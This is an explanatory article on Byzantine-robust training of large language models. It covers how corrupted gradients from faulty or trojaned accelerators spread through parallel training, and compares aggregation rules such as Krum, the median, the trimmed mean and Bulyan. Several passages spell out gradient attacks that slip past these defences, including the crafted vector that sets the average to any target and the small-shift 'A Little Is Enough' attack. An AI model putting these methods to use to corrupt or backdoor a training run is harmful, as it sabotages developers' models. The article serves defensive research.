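# Byzantine-robust training on accelerators that return corrupted gradients

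## How does one corrupted accelerator reach the whole model?

Byzantine-robust training is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may return wrong results. A large language model and its training data are too big for one chip, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, the chips (GPUs, or Google's TPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. The accelerators pool their results at every step, so a wrong number from one of them can end up in the parameters that all of them share.

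The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At each step, the training software feeds a batch of text through the model, measures the error of its predictions and computes a gradient, which is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased. The software then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. A large run repeats this for weeks or months.

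### One step of data-parallel training

We first take a model small enough to fit on one accelerator. In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and receives different text. It runs the text forward through the layers, keeping the activations (the intermediate values each layer passes to the next), then works backward from the error to compute the gradient for its share of the batch. An all-reduce then sums the gradients across accelerators and returns the sum to all of them. Dividing by the number of replicas gives the average, which, if the shares are equal, matches the gradient a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, up to rounding. Every replica applies the same update to the same parameters, so the copies stay identical. In plain data parallelism this exchange happens once per step, as Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026)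 note in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, in their comparison of training layouts at NVIDIA.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a ring all-reduce that Meta built for its largest training jobs, in which each GPU exchanges data only with its two neighbours. In a ring, the software cuts the gradient into chunks. Each chunk travels round as a running total, to which every accelerator adds its own values, and the finished totals then travel round again so that every accelerator has a copy. Because the values are summed along the way, no machine ever holds all the separate gradients at once.

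A corrupted accelerator needs no special access to reach the others, because its wrong values go into the running total that every replica uses to update its parameters. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, a system for locating faults during training, notes that the total does not show which contribution was wrong. Comparing the replicas afterwards does not identify it either, because they have all made the same wrong update. Later steps start from the altered parameters, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) may contain them too, so restarting from the latest one can bring the damage back.

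A mistake in the addition has the same effect as a wrong gradient, since it shifts the same total. A mistake made while the finished totals are being passed around the ring reaches only the accelerators further along, so the replicas drift apart.

### Splitting one model over many accelerators

A replica of a frontier model does not fit on one chip. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, but at two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up 810 GB. Each replica is therefore spread across a group of accelerators, and there are two main ways to divide the model among them.

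Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of a single layer across accelerators. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices that multiply the activations, and a typical block uses two in a row, *W* and then *V*. With eight accelerators, each one holds an eighth of the columns of *W* and the matching eighth of the rows of *V*. Accelerator *i* computes a partial result *Yᵢ*, and the eight accelerators add their results with a small all-reduce among themselves to get the block's output, *Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₈*. This all-reduce happens in every layer, so engineers run it on the fastest links. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational report on a 504-GPU cluster, describes the usual arrangement, in which the eight GPUs inside one server handle tensor parallelism over direct chip-to-chip links and the gradient all-reduce runs between servers over the slower network.

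Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer, placing successive groups of layers on different accelerators. Each stage passes its activations forward to the next. In the backward pass, each stage sends the previous one the gradient of the error with respect to the activations it received. Neighbouring stages exchange nothing else, so this split needs little communication. The drawback is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of the batch arrives, and the first stage has nothing to do while the last pieces pass through the later stages.

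Both splits let an error spread within a replica before gradients are combined across replicas. Suppose one accelerator in the third stage computes a wrong *Yᵢ* on the forward pass. The sum *Y* is then wrong, so all eight accelerators in its group continue from a wrong value, and every later stage receives activations computed from it. This makes the loss wrong, and with it the gradients in every stage, including the two before the faulty one. If the fault occurs on the backward pass instead, it corrupts the gradients of the faulty stage and the ones before it, but not those of later stages, which have already been computed. A tiny error may fade as it passes through the layers, but in principle one wrong multiplication can change nearly every entry of its replica's gradient.

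A robust aggregation rule treats each replica as one worker. In the literature on these rules, a worker is whatever submits one gradient for aggregation, which in a large run is the whole group of accelerators running one copy of the model. If any accelerator in the group is corrupted, the worker is corrupted.

### The Llama 3 405B layout

Meta's 2024 paper describes a training run whose main stage used 16,384 GPUs. Tensor parallelism split each layer over 8 GPUs, and pipeline parallelism divided the model's 126 layers into 16 stages of about eight layers each, so one replica took 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, or sixteen servers. There were 128 replicas. At each step, every replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 16 million tokens across all replicas. Each GPU computed roughly three billion entries of its replica's gradient, then combined them with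 the entries from the matching GPUs in the other 127 replicas.

Meta departed from the textbook step above by using fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator receives the summed gradients for only a slice of the parameters, updates that slice and then shares the new values. The replicas still add up all 128 gradients, so a corrupted gradient reaches every parameter it covers.

The layout changed even within that run. For training on long documents, Meta kept the 16,384 GPUs but also split each sequence across 16 groups, a technique called context parallelism. Each replica then used 2,048 GPUs, leaving only 8 replicas.

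Larger jobs have appeared since. Meta reports using 32,000 GPUs to pre-train Llama 4 Behemoth, and Si and colleagues describe communication software for Llama 4 jobs of about 100,000 GPUs. In their design, each replica group trains a full model and combines gradients with the other groups once per step. Meta replaces a failed group with a new one of about 4,000 GPUs. If the other groups are the same size, a 100,000-GPU job would have about 25 replicas, which suggests that a machine six times as large can easily have fewer workers to compare. The tensor-and-pipeline recipe isn't fixed either. Fan and colleagues ran a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, in a throughput test rather than a full training run, with a scheme that stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each weight just before use. On a smaller benchmark, their scheme was about 1.3 times as fast as a tuned recipe with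 pipeline parallelism.

### Why the average cannot cope with one bad worker

One corrupted gradient can outweigh 127 good ones in an average because nothing limits its size. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any linear combination of the gradients, not only the plain average.

In their model *n* workers send vectors *V₁, …, Vₙ* to a server, which they assume to be reliable, and the server combines them. Take any rule that is a weighted sum,

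*F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ*,

with no weight equal to zero. The average is the case where every weight is 1/*n*. Let worker *n* be the bad one, and let *U* be any vector at all that an attacker would like the server to use. Setting *F = U* and solving for *Vₙ* gives

*Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ*.

Such a vector always exists because *λₙ* is not zero, so we can divide by it. If the bad worker sends this vector, the result is exactly *U*. For the plain average, the formula becomes *Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)*, which is the target times the number of workers, minus the sum of what the others sent.

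If three correct workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for a single parameter, an attacker who controls a fourth worker can make the average −1 by sending 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7. The model then takes a step uphill on the loss. In the Llama 3 layout, if 127 correct replicas all sent about the same gradient *g*, the last one could reverse the update by sending −255*g*.

Changing the weights does not protect the scheme, because the bad worker can offset a smaller *λₙ* by sending a longer vector. Blanchard and colleagues note that setting *λₙ* to zero would work, but that requires already knowing which worker is bad.

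The proof lets the bad worker see everyone else's gradient before it sends its own, which no broken chip does, but the worker needs this only to control the average precisely. If it sends a very large multiple of some direction, the average points almost exactly in that direction whatever the others sent. A hardware fault can have the same effect. Meta summed the Llama 3 gradients in 32-bit floating point, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵. Dividing by 128 still leaves about 3 × 10³³.

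The result has two limits. First, it applies to the combined gradient, which Blanchard and colleagues scale by a step size and subtract directly from the parameters. Real runs pass the gradient through an optimizer such as AdamW before updating the parameters. The optimizer rescales each entry by its recent history, so a gradient that is a billion times too large does not move the parameters a billion times too far, but the optimizer on every replica still receives a wrong input. Second, the vectors in these examples are so large that they would be easy to spot. Rules such as Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean take advantage of this by avoiding weighted sums, but corruptions small enough to pass for ordinary gradients are harder to handle.

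### Faults, trojans and Byzantine workers

A gradient can be wrong for quite different reasons, and the reason determines how bad it is likely to be.

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without raising an error. For example, a marginal circuit might multiply two numbers and return a valid-looking but wrong product. Meta attributes six of the interruptions it lists for the Llama 3 run to SDC. Nobody chooses the wrong value, so it has no particular aim and may be huge or negligible. The Llama 4 software that Si and colleagues describe can drop a failed replica group and continue with the rest, but it must first detect the failure, and a chip that returns wrong numbers on time looks healthy.

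A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, made during design, fabrication or packaging, that often lies dormant until triggered. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, lists model corruption, information theft and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) among the possible uses of a trojan in a GPU or TPU. It cites no case of one in a working accelerator, so the threat is inferred from what the hardware would allow. Unlike silent data corruption (SDC), a trojan can serve a purpose, and its designer can make the errors rare and modest or confine them to chosen conditions. But the circuit must be small enough to escape inspection, and it can act only on data that pass through its own chip.

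A Byzantine worker has none of those constraints. It may send any values at all, including values an attacker has chosen after seeing what every other worker sends, and several Byzantine workers may coordinate. No physical chip behaves like this, but a guarantee against this worst case covers every weaker source of error without anyone having to model the source. Blanchard and colleagues also have in mind mundane failures where the hardware is sound, such as stalled processes or a biased division of the data. A rule that handles random faults well may still fail against a clever attacker, which may be acceptable to a company worried only about ageing chips.

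The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In it, divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan even though some of the others are traitors who may tell different people different things. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Training with a reliable server is easier because each worker reports once, only to the server, and so cannot send conflicting reports to different recipients.

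The remaining assumption is an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the workers being compared are correct. Any rule that uses only the gradients needs some such assumption. Suppose 64 of the 128 Llama 3 replicas send vectors near one point and the other 64 send vectors near another. The rule receives the same input whichever cluster is correct, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. It also can't look for exact agreement, because correct replicas process different text and their gradients therefore differ.

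The number of corrupted replicas the assumption allows depends on the layout. Wang compiled the published configurations in the first four rows below, and the last row is Meta's long-document stage. The final column gives the largest whole number below half the replicas.

| Configuration | Accelerators | Accelerators per replica | Replicas | Most corrupted replicas that leave an honest majority |
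|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron 1T (NVIDIA) | 3,072 | 512 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | 768 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| MegaScale 175B (ByteDance) | 12,288 | 64 | 192 | 95 |
| Llama 3 405B, main stage (Meta) | 16,384 | 128 | 128 | 63 |
| Llama 3 405B, long documents (Meta) | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 | 3 |

Because one corrupted accelerator corrupts its whole replica's gradient, these margins are smaller than they look. In the main stage of Llama 3 training, 64 corrupted accelerators (0.4% of the total) would eliminate the honest majority if each were in a different replica. In the long-document stage, four would be enough.

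That is still a comfortable margin for random faults. Wang cites a production report on ByteRobust, ByteDance's fault-management system, which found that failures normally strike single servers independently and that usually only one or two servers are faulty at a time. The argument depends on this independence. Chips that share a design and a factory can also share a flaw or a trojan, and then the number of corrupted replicas may jump from one to all.

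## How do Krum, the median and the trimmed mean limit bad gradients?

Honest workers compute gradients from different text but at the same parameters, so their gradients tend to be close to one another. Every rule that replaces the average relies on this and gives little or no influence to a gradient far from the others. The rules differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

Suppose *n* workers send vectors *V₁, …, Vₙ*, each with *d* entries (one per parameter), and at most *f* of the workers are bad. An example with *d* = 1 shows most of what the rules do. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02, and two bad workers send −10 each. The average of all seven values is −14.9/7, or about −2.13, so an update using this average would move the parameter the wrong way.

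### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter *k*, the server sorts the *n* values that the workers sent and takes the middle one (or, if *n* is even, the average of the two middle ones). In the example, the sorted list is −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, so the median is the fourth value, 0.9.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server discards the *t* largest and the *t* smallest values and averages the rest:

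*gₖ* = (sum of the remaining values) / (*n* − 2*t*).

With *t* = 2, the values 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 remain, and their mean is about 0.87.

The median and the trimmed mean always lie between the smallest and largest honest values, provided fewer than half of the workers are bad and, for the trimmed mean, *t* is at least *f*. If *f* is below *n*/2, the bad values cannot fill the top half of the sorted list, so the median cannot lie above every honest value. For the trimmed mean, at most *f* values can lie above the highest honest one, and trimming removes them all. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the list. The bad workers could send −10 million instead of −10 without changing either result. A third bad worker, sending −10 in place of the honest 1.4, would lower the median to 0.7, and a fourth would lower it to −10.

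The bad workers still have some effect. The two bad values at the bottom move the median one place down the list from 1.0, the median of the honest values alone. The trimmed mean drops the two −10s but also the honest 1.1 and 1.4, so it averages only the three lowest honest values. Unlike the median, it also needs an upper bound on *f* in advance to set *t*.

Sorting takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations per parameter, or *d*·*n* log *n* for all *d* parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as conceptually simple and fast, with good performance when there are few parameters. Because they work parameter by parameter, the result may be a vector that no worker sent. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), and the model does not move.

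### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to compare whole gradient vectors. They developed it from two rules that don't work.

One rule returns the submitted vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. A single bad worker cannot exploit this rule, but two can, because the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is their mean. One bad worker sends a very large vector, which pulls the mean away from the honest vectors, and the other sends the mean itself. In the seven-worker example, suppose they send −100 and −15.8, where −15.8 is the average of all seven values. Its total squared distance to the others is about 8,500, against more than 10,400 for any honest value, so the rule returns −15.8.

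The other is to examine every group of *n* − *f* vectors and keep the most tightly clustered one. This resists the trick above, but with 128 workers, 12 of them bad, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ groups to check at every training step.

Krum combines the two ideas by counting only a vector's nearest neighbours. The score of worker *i* is

*s(i)* = sum of ‖*Vᵢ − Vⱼ*‖² over the *n − f − 2* vectors *Vⱼ* closest to *Vᵢ*,

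where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The rule returns the vector with the lowest score, unchanged. With seven workers and *f* = 2, each score uses the three nearest others.

| Value sent | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | **0.09** |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
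| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −10 (both) | −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 + 114.49 + 118.81 | 233.30 |

Krum returns 0.9. It scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The two bad values are identical, but each one's other two neighbours are honest values more than ten units away, so both bad values score worse than 0.9.

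Krum needs *n*, the number of workers, to exceed 2*f* + 2, where *f* is the number of bad workers. The proof requires at least one honest vector among the *n − f − 2* nearest neighbours used to score each vector. Up to *f* of those neighbours can be bad, which leaves at least *n* − 2*f* − 2 honest ones. Seven workers with three bad ones break the condition. Each score uses two neighbours, so if all three bad workers send −10, their vectors each have a score of zero and Krum returns −10.

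Krum can return a bad vector even when the condition holds. If both bad workers send 0.8 instead of −10, Krum selects 0.8 because it has the lowest score, 0.02, compared with 0.03 for 0.9. But a vector must be close to honest ones to score that low, which limits the harm. Blanchard and colleagues base their proof on this.

Krum takes on the order of *n*²(*d* + log *n*) operations for *n* workers and gradients with *d* entries. Most of these operations compute distances, because the server compares every pair of vectors across all *d* entries. With 128 workers there are 8,128 pairs.

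### The geometric median, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

The geometric median is the point *y*, not necessarily one of the submitted vectors, that minimises the sum of distances ‖*y − V₁*‖ + … + ‖*y − Vₙ*‖. Because the distances are not squared, a vector a million units away pulls on *y* no harder than one that is one unit away, so a minority cannot move *y* arbitrarily far. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median, so it returns 0.9 in the example. With more parameters, it has no closed formula, so the server has to approximate it in repeated passes, each taking on the order of *n·d* operations.

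Krum discards every worker's gradient but one. Multi-Krum averages the *m* best vectors instead. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum, removing the vector it selects, and repeating until *m* are chosen, which multiplies the computation by *m*. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), a system for robust training built on Google's TensorFlow, computes the scores once and averages the *m* vectors with the lowest scores, for any *m* up to *n − f − 2*. In the example, *m* can be 3, and Multi-Krum averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.0.

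Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), addresses a weakness of whole-vector distances. Honest gradients differ slightly in every entry, and over *d* entries these differences add up to a distance of about √*d* times the typical difference in one, or about 640,000 times for 405 billion parameters. A bad vector can match the honest ones almost everywhere and differ by that whole distance in a single entry. Bulyan therefore runs Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* vectors, then, for each parameter, averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to their median. At most *f* of the selected vectors are bad, so if a bad value is included in that average, more than *f* honest values lie at least as far from the median as it does.

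Bulyan requires at least 4*f* + 3 workers, so the toy example would need eleven. It still takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations because, as Damaskinos and colleagues point out, the server can compute the distances once and only update the scores as it removes vectors.

The table applies these conditions to the two Llama 3 layouts, with 128 replicas in the main stage and 8 in the long-document stage.

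| Rule | Condition | Bad replicas tolerated, of 128 | Of 8 | Operations per step (order of) | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none may be bad | 0 | 0 | *nd* | −2.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | *n* > 2*f* | 63 | 3 | *dn* log *n* | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | *n* > 2*f*, *t* ≥ *f* | 63 | 3 | *dn* log *n* | 0.87 |
| Geometric median | *n* > 2*f* | 63 | 3 | *nd* per pass | 0.9 |
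| Krum | *n* > 2*f* + 2 | 62 | 2 | *n*²(*d* + log *n*) | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum | *n* > 2*f* + 2 | 62 | 2 | *n*²(*d* + log *n*) | 1.0 (*m* = 3) |
| Bulyan | *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 | 31 | 1 | *n*²*d* | too few workers |

### Why no rule works once half the workers are bad

Every condition in the table requires *f* < *n*/2, and no other rule could avoid this limit. We can prove this by measuring the error in the earlier example of two clusters of 64 replicas.

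Let *n* = 2*f*, with half the workers sending the vector *a* and the other half *b*. The right answer is *a* if the first half is honest and *b* if the second half is, but the rule returns the same output *y* in both scenarios. By the triangle inequality, its errors ‖*y − a*‖ and ‖*y − b*‖ add up to at least ‖*a − b*‖, so in at least one scenario the error is at least half the distance between *a* and *b*. The attacker can make that distance as large as it likes. In each scenario the honest workers all send the same vector, so the error does not come from noise in their gradients.

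If more than half of the workers are bad, the attacker can make as many of them send *b* as there are honest workers and have the rest send any values. The two scenarios are then indistinguishable again. Randomizing the rule does not help, because its output has the same distribution in both scenarios. The argument covers only rules that use nothing but the gradients. A server that could recompute some of the gradients on trusted hardware would have a way to tell the scenarios apart.

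### What the theorems guarantee

Below the one-half limit, the question is how close the output comes to the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues ask for a fairly modest property, which they call (α, *f*)-Byzantine resilience. Let *g* be the true gradient, the one that unlimited data would give, and *F* the output of the rule. The main condition is

⟨E*F*, *g*⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖*g*‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees, where E*F* is the average output over the random choice of data. The inner product on the left is positive when the average output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so a small step against it lowers the loss on average. A second condition bounds the size of the output, up to its fourth moment, in terms of the size of honest gradients, so that rare but enormous outputs cannot ruin the run.

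Krum satisfies this if *n* > 2*f* + 2 and honest gradients are accurate enough. If √*d*·σ is the typical distance between one honest gradient and *g*, the requirement is η·√*d*·σ < ‖*g*‖, with

η² = 2 ( *n − f* + [ *f*(*n − f* − 2) + *f*²(*n − f* − 1) ] / (*n* − 2*f* − 2) ).

With 128 workers, one of them bad, η is about 16, so this condition requires the noise in each replica's gradient to be less than a sixteenth of the gradient's length. At *f* = 12, η is 24, and at *f* = 62, the most Krum tolerates, it is about 500. The noise falls only with the square root of the amount of text each replica processes, so a sixteenfold reduction takes 256 times the text.

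The theorem does not cover the seven-worker example. There η is about 7.3 and the honest values have a spread of about 0.23 around 1.02, so η times the spread is about 1.7, well above the gradient. Krum still returns a good answer, 0.9, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The condition will also fail late in training, because the gradient shrinks and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that, with suitably shrinking step sizes and some assumptions about the shape of the loss, training reaches a region where the gradient has norm at most η√*d*·σ. Damaskinos and colleagues call this weak resilience, because a model can settle in a flat region and still perform badly. Strong resilience also requires every entry of the output to lie, on average, within a distance of order 1/√*d* of the same entry in some honest gradient, and they prove that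 Bulyan achieves it.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, ask how much accuracy the median and the trimmed mean give up. Each worker holds *b* examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The error is the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones, for a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Leaving out constants, logarithms and *d*, they prove

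trimmed mean: (*f/n*) · 1/√*b* + 1/√(*nb*)

median: (*f/n*) · 1/√*b* + 1/√(*nb*) + 1/*b*.

The factor 1/√*b* is the noise in one honest worker's gradient. Bad workers can send values within that noise and shift the result by roughly their share of the workers times the size of the noise, which gives the term (*f/n*)/√*b*. In the example, bad values at one end move the median about *f*/2 places along the sorted list. Honest values are densest near the middle, so this shifts the median by about *f/n* times their spread.

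The term 1/√(*nb*) is the sampling error from having *nb* examples in total, and it is present even with no bad workers. It is larger than the bad workers' term as long as *f* is below about √*n*, or 11 of 128 replicas. The last term applies only to the median. If the gradients are lopsided around their mean, the median differs from the mean by an amount that shrinks as 1/*b*.

Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do better than the first two terms. Their lower bound is for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, and it follows from a milder version of the two-scenario argument. If the true mean shifts by about *f/n* times one worker's noise, the honest reports before and after the shift overlap so much that *f* faulty workers can make up the difference, and no algorithm can tell which mean is right. The trimmed mean therefore matches the best possible rate, and the median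 does too when *b* is at least comparable to *n*. Whether Llama 3 meets that condition depends on whether *b* counts sequences or tokens. Each replica handled 16 sequences per step, fewer than the 128 replicas, but about 131,000 tokens, and tokens from the same document are hardly independent.

"Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning: Towards Optimal Statistical Rates" (Yin et al., 2018) tests the median and the trimmed mean on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with the training data split among 40 simulated workers. Two of the workers computed gradients from wrong labels (every digit *y* became 9 − *y*). Averaging the gradients gave 76.8% accuracy, against 88.0% with no bad workers. The median gave 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The bad gradients had ordinary sizes, so a simple check for huge values would have missed them.

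The assumptions matter more at the scale of a language model. Assuming independent data from one distribution is reasonable for a single company's cluster, where every replica draws from the same shuffled text, but much less so for phones that each hold one person's messages. Both analyses also assume gradients have bounded variance. For the median, Yin and colleagues also bound the skewness of each entry's distribution, and for the trimmed mean they require extreme values to be exponentially rare.

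The number of parameters is where the theory stops being useful. The theorem for the median requires

*f/n* + √( *d* · log(…) / (*n − f*) ) + 0.47 *S*/√*b* < 1/2,

where *S* measures the lopsidedness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The middle term alone implies more than four workers per parameter, which for Llama 3 405B means over a trillion replicas. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to *d*. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on *d* may not be optimal.

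According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if we know only that the honest noise is bounded in every direction, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean must be √*d* times larger than those of the best estimators, where *d* is the number of parameters. Both rules treat each parameter separately, so bad workers can add a small shift to every entry, and together these shifts form a vector √*d* times as long as each one. The guarantees are a good reason to expect robust behaviour in small models, but for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters the evidence has to come from experiments.

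### The robustness coefficient and the 2026 proof for Multi-Krum

Newer work drops the assumptions about how honest gradients are distributed and asks what can happen for any set of vectors whatever. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as

κ* = the largest possible value of ‖*F* − honest mean‖² / (honest variance),

where the maximum runs over all possible inputs and all ways of choosing which *n − f* workers are honest. The honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their own mean. So κ* measures the worst error a rule can make, in units of how much the honest workers disagree among themselves.

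In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.0536. The median and Krum are each off by 0.12, so the ratio of their squared error to the variance is 0.27. The ratio is 0.44 for the trimmed mean and 185 for the average. The average's ratio grows without limit as the bad workers send larger numbers, so its κ* is infinite. A finite κ* matters for training because, under an existing convergence theorem for distributed training, the remaining error grows at most in proportion to κ*.

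No rule can have a coefficient below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Suppose *n* − *f* workers send 0 and *f* workers send 1. If the workers sending 1 are bad, the honest variance is 0, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0. If the bad workers are instead *f* of those sending 0, the rule receives the same values and still returns 0, but the honest mean is now *f*/(*n* − *f*). The squared error divided by the honest variance is then *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). For 128 workers, this lower bound is 0.008 with one bad worker, 0.5 with 32 and 31.5 with 63. The coefficient must grow without limit as *f* approaches half of *n*, which is consistent with the two-scenario proof.

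The main result of Bareilles and colleagues is an upper bound on κ* for Multi-Krum. They divide each score by *n − f*, so that it becomes an average squared distance, and their proof has two steps. First, the *m* lowest scores average at most twice the honest variance, because the honest vectors themselves achieve that and the selected ones can only do better. Second, a vector with a low score must lie near the honest mean, because its *n − f* nearest vectors include at least *n* − 2*f* honest ones. Together these give, for every *m*,

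κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (*n − f*)/(*n* − 2*f*),

where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. When *m* is larger, a better bound takes over, because at most *f* of the *m* averaged vectors can be bad and their combined weight is at most *f/m*. With few bad workers this happens once *m* passes about 17% of *n*, and the bound is lowest at *m = n − f*.

Krum is the case *m* = 1 of multi-Krum. The new upper bound is only a slight improvement, with 5.83 in place of 6. The new lower bound, (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 2*f* + 2) for even *n*, is more informative. Suppose 63 workers send 1 and 65 send 0, with one bad worker among the 65. The honest mean is about a half, but Krum has to return one of the submitted vectors, so its squared error is about as large as the honest variance however few workers are bad.

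| Rule | 100 workers, 10 bad: κ* is between | 128 workers, 1 bad: κ* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 and 6.56 | 0.98 and 5.87 |
| Multi-Krum, *m = n − f* | 0.50 and 2.62 | 0.03 and 1.29 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Multi-Krum has the smaller bounds in both columns, which fits Bareilles and colleagues' report that practitioners prefer it. But the ranges overlap, so the bounds alone do not prove that its true coefficient is smaller. The upper bound is also somewhat loose. With no bad workers and *m = n*, Multi-Krum is just the average and makes no error, yet the formula gives 1.

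In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues published a proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 proof as the first, although El Mhamdi is an author of both papers. The 2019 proof covers (α, *f*)-resilience, which concerns the average direction of the output, and it applies only when the noise in honest gradients is small relative to their length. The 2026 bound holds for every input, with no condition on the noise.

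Bareilles and colleagues also define the scores slightly differently. They count the *n − f* nearest vectors including the vector itself, which in the seven-worker example means four others instead of three. Krum then returns 1.0 instead of 0.9, and Multi-Krum with *m* = 5 averages exactly the honest values and returns 1.02. With the extra neighbour, Krum also handles three bad workers out of seven, because the score of each −10 now includes its distance to at least one honest value. The new upper bounds hold whenever *n* exceeds 2*f*, but the proof of the Multi-Krum lower bound in the table needs *n* above 3*f*. Bareilles and colleagues leave open how large κ* is for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, so a precise comparison of Multi-Krum with these rules is not yet possible.

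## Which corrupted gradients get through anyway, and what has been done about it?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean offer much less protection against a bad gradient that lies among the honest ones than against an outlier. When both bad workers in the seven-worker example send 0.8, Krum returns 0.8 and the median and the trimmed mean both return 0.9, while the honest mean is 1.02. The plain average of all seven values is about 0.96, which is closer to the honest mean than the result of any of the three methods.

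No rule could pick out the 0.8s from these numbers alone, because two of the honest values, 0.7 and 1.4, are further from the mean. An error of 0.22 does little harm in one step, but bad workers can push in the same direction at every step, so their errors add up. Honest errors vary in direction from step to step and largely cancel.

### Small shifts that repeat

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that uses small shifts in the gradient. For each parameter, the bad workers estimate the mean and standard deviation σ of what honest workers will send, then all send the mean plus a small multiple *z* of σ. If every worker draws from the same data, a group of bad workers can estimate both numbers from its own batches, without seeing anyone else's gradient.

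Bad workers control the median when their shared value falls in the middle of the sorted list, which requires some honest values to lie beyond it. With 24 bad workers out of 50, two honest values are enough. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them lie more than 1.75σ above the mean, so *z* can be about 1.75. The largest possible *z* shrinks quickly as the number of bad workers falls. For 128 replicas, the same formula gives *z* ≈ 2 with 62 bad replicas, 0.2 with 12, and 0 with one.

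The experiments used 51 workers and small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the workers bad and *z* = 1, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain average. These must be relative falls, so Krum ended near 20%. For that share of bad workers, *z* = 1 is above the formula's limit of about 0.5, so the attack can do this damage without controlling the median.

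Krum did worst because it returns one vector unchanged, so when that vector is a bad one the whole shift goes through. Even with 5% bad workers, it lost a third of its accuracy. The average dilutes the shift to a fifth of σ, but it is not a defence, since one very large vector still controls it. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the server's rule can have one worker send a very large vector and the others send small shifts.

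### Pushing the update in the wrong direction

A small step lowers the loss only if the inner product of the combined gradient and the true one is positive. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe in *Fall of Empires* that a bound on the distance between the two vectors does not ensure this. For example, if the true gradient is 0.1 and the combined gradient can be off by up to 0.3, the combined gradient can have the wrong sign.

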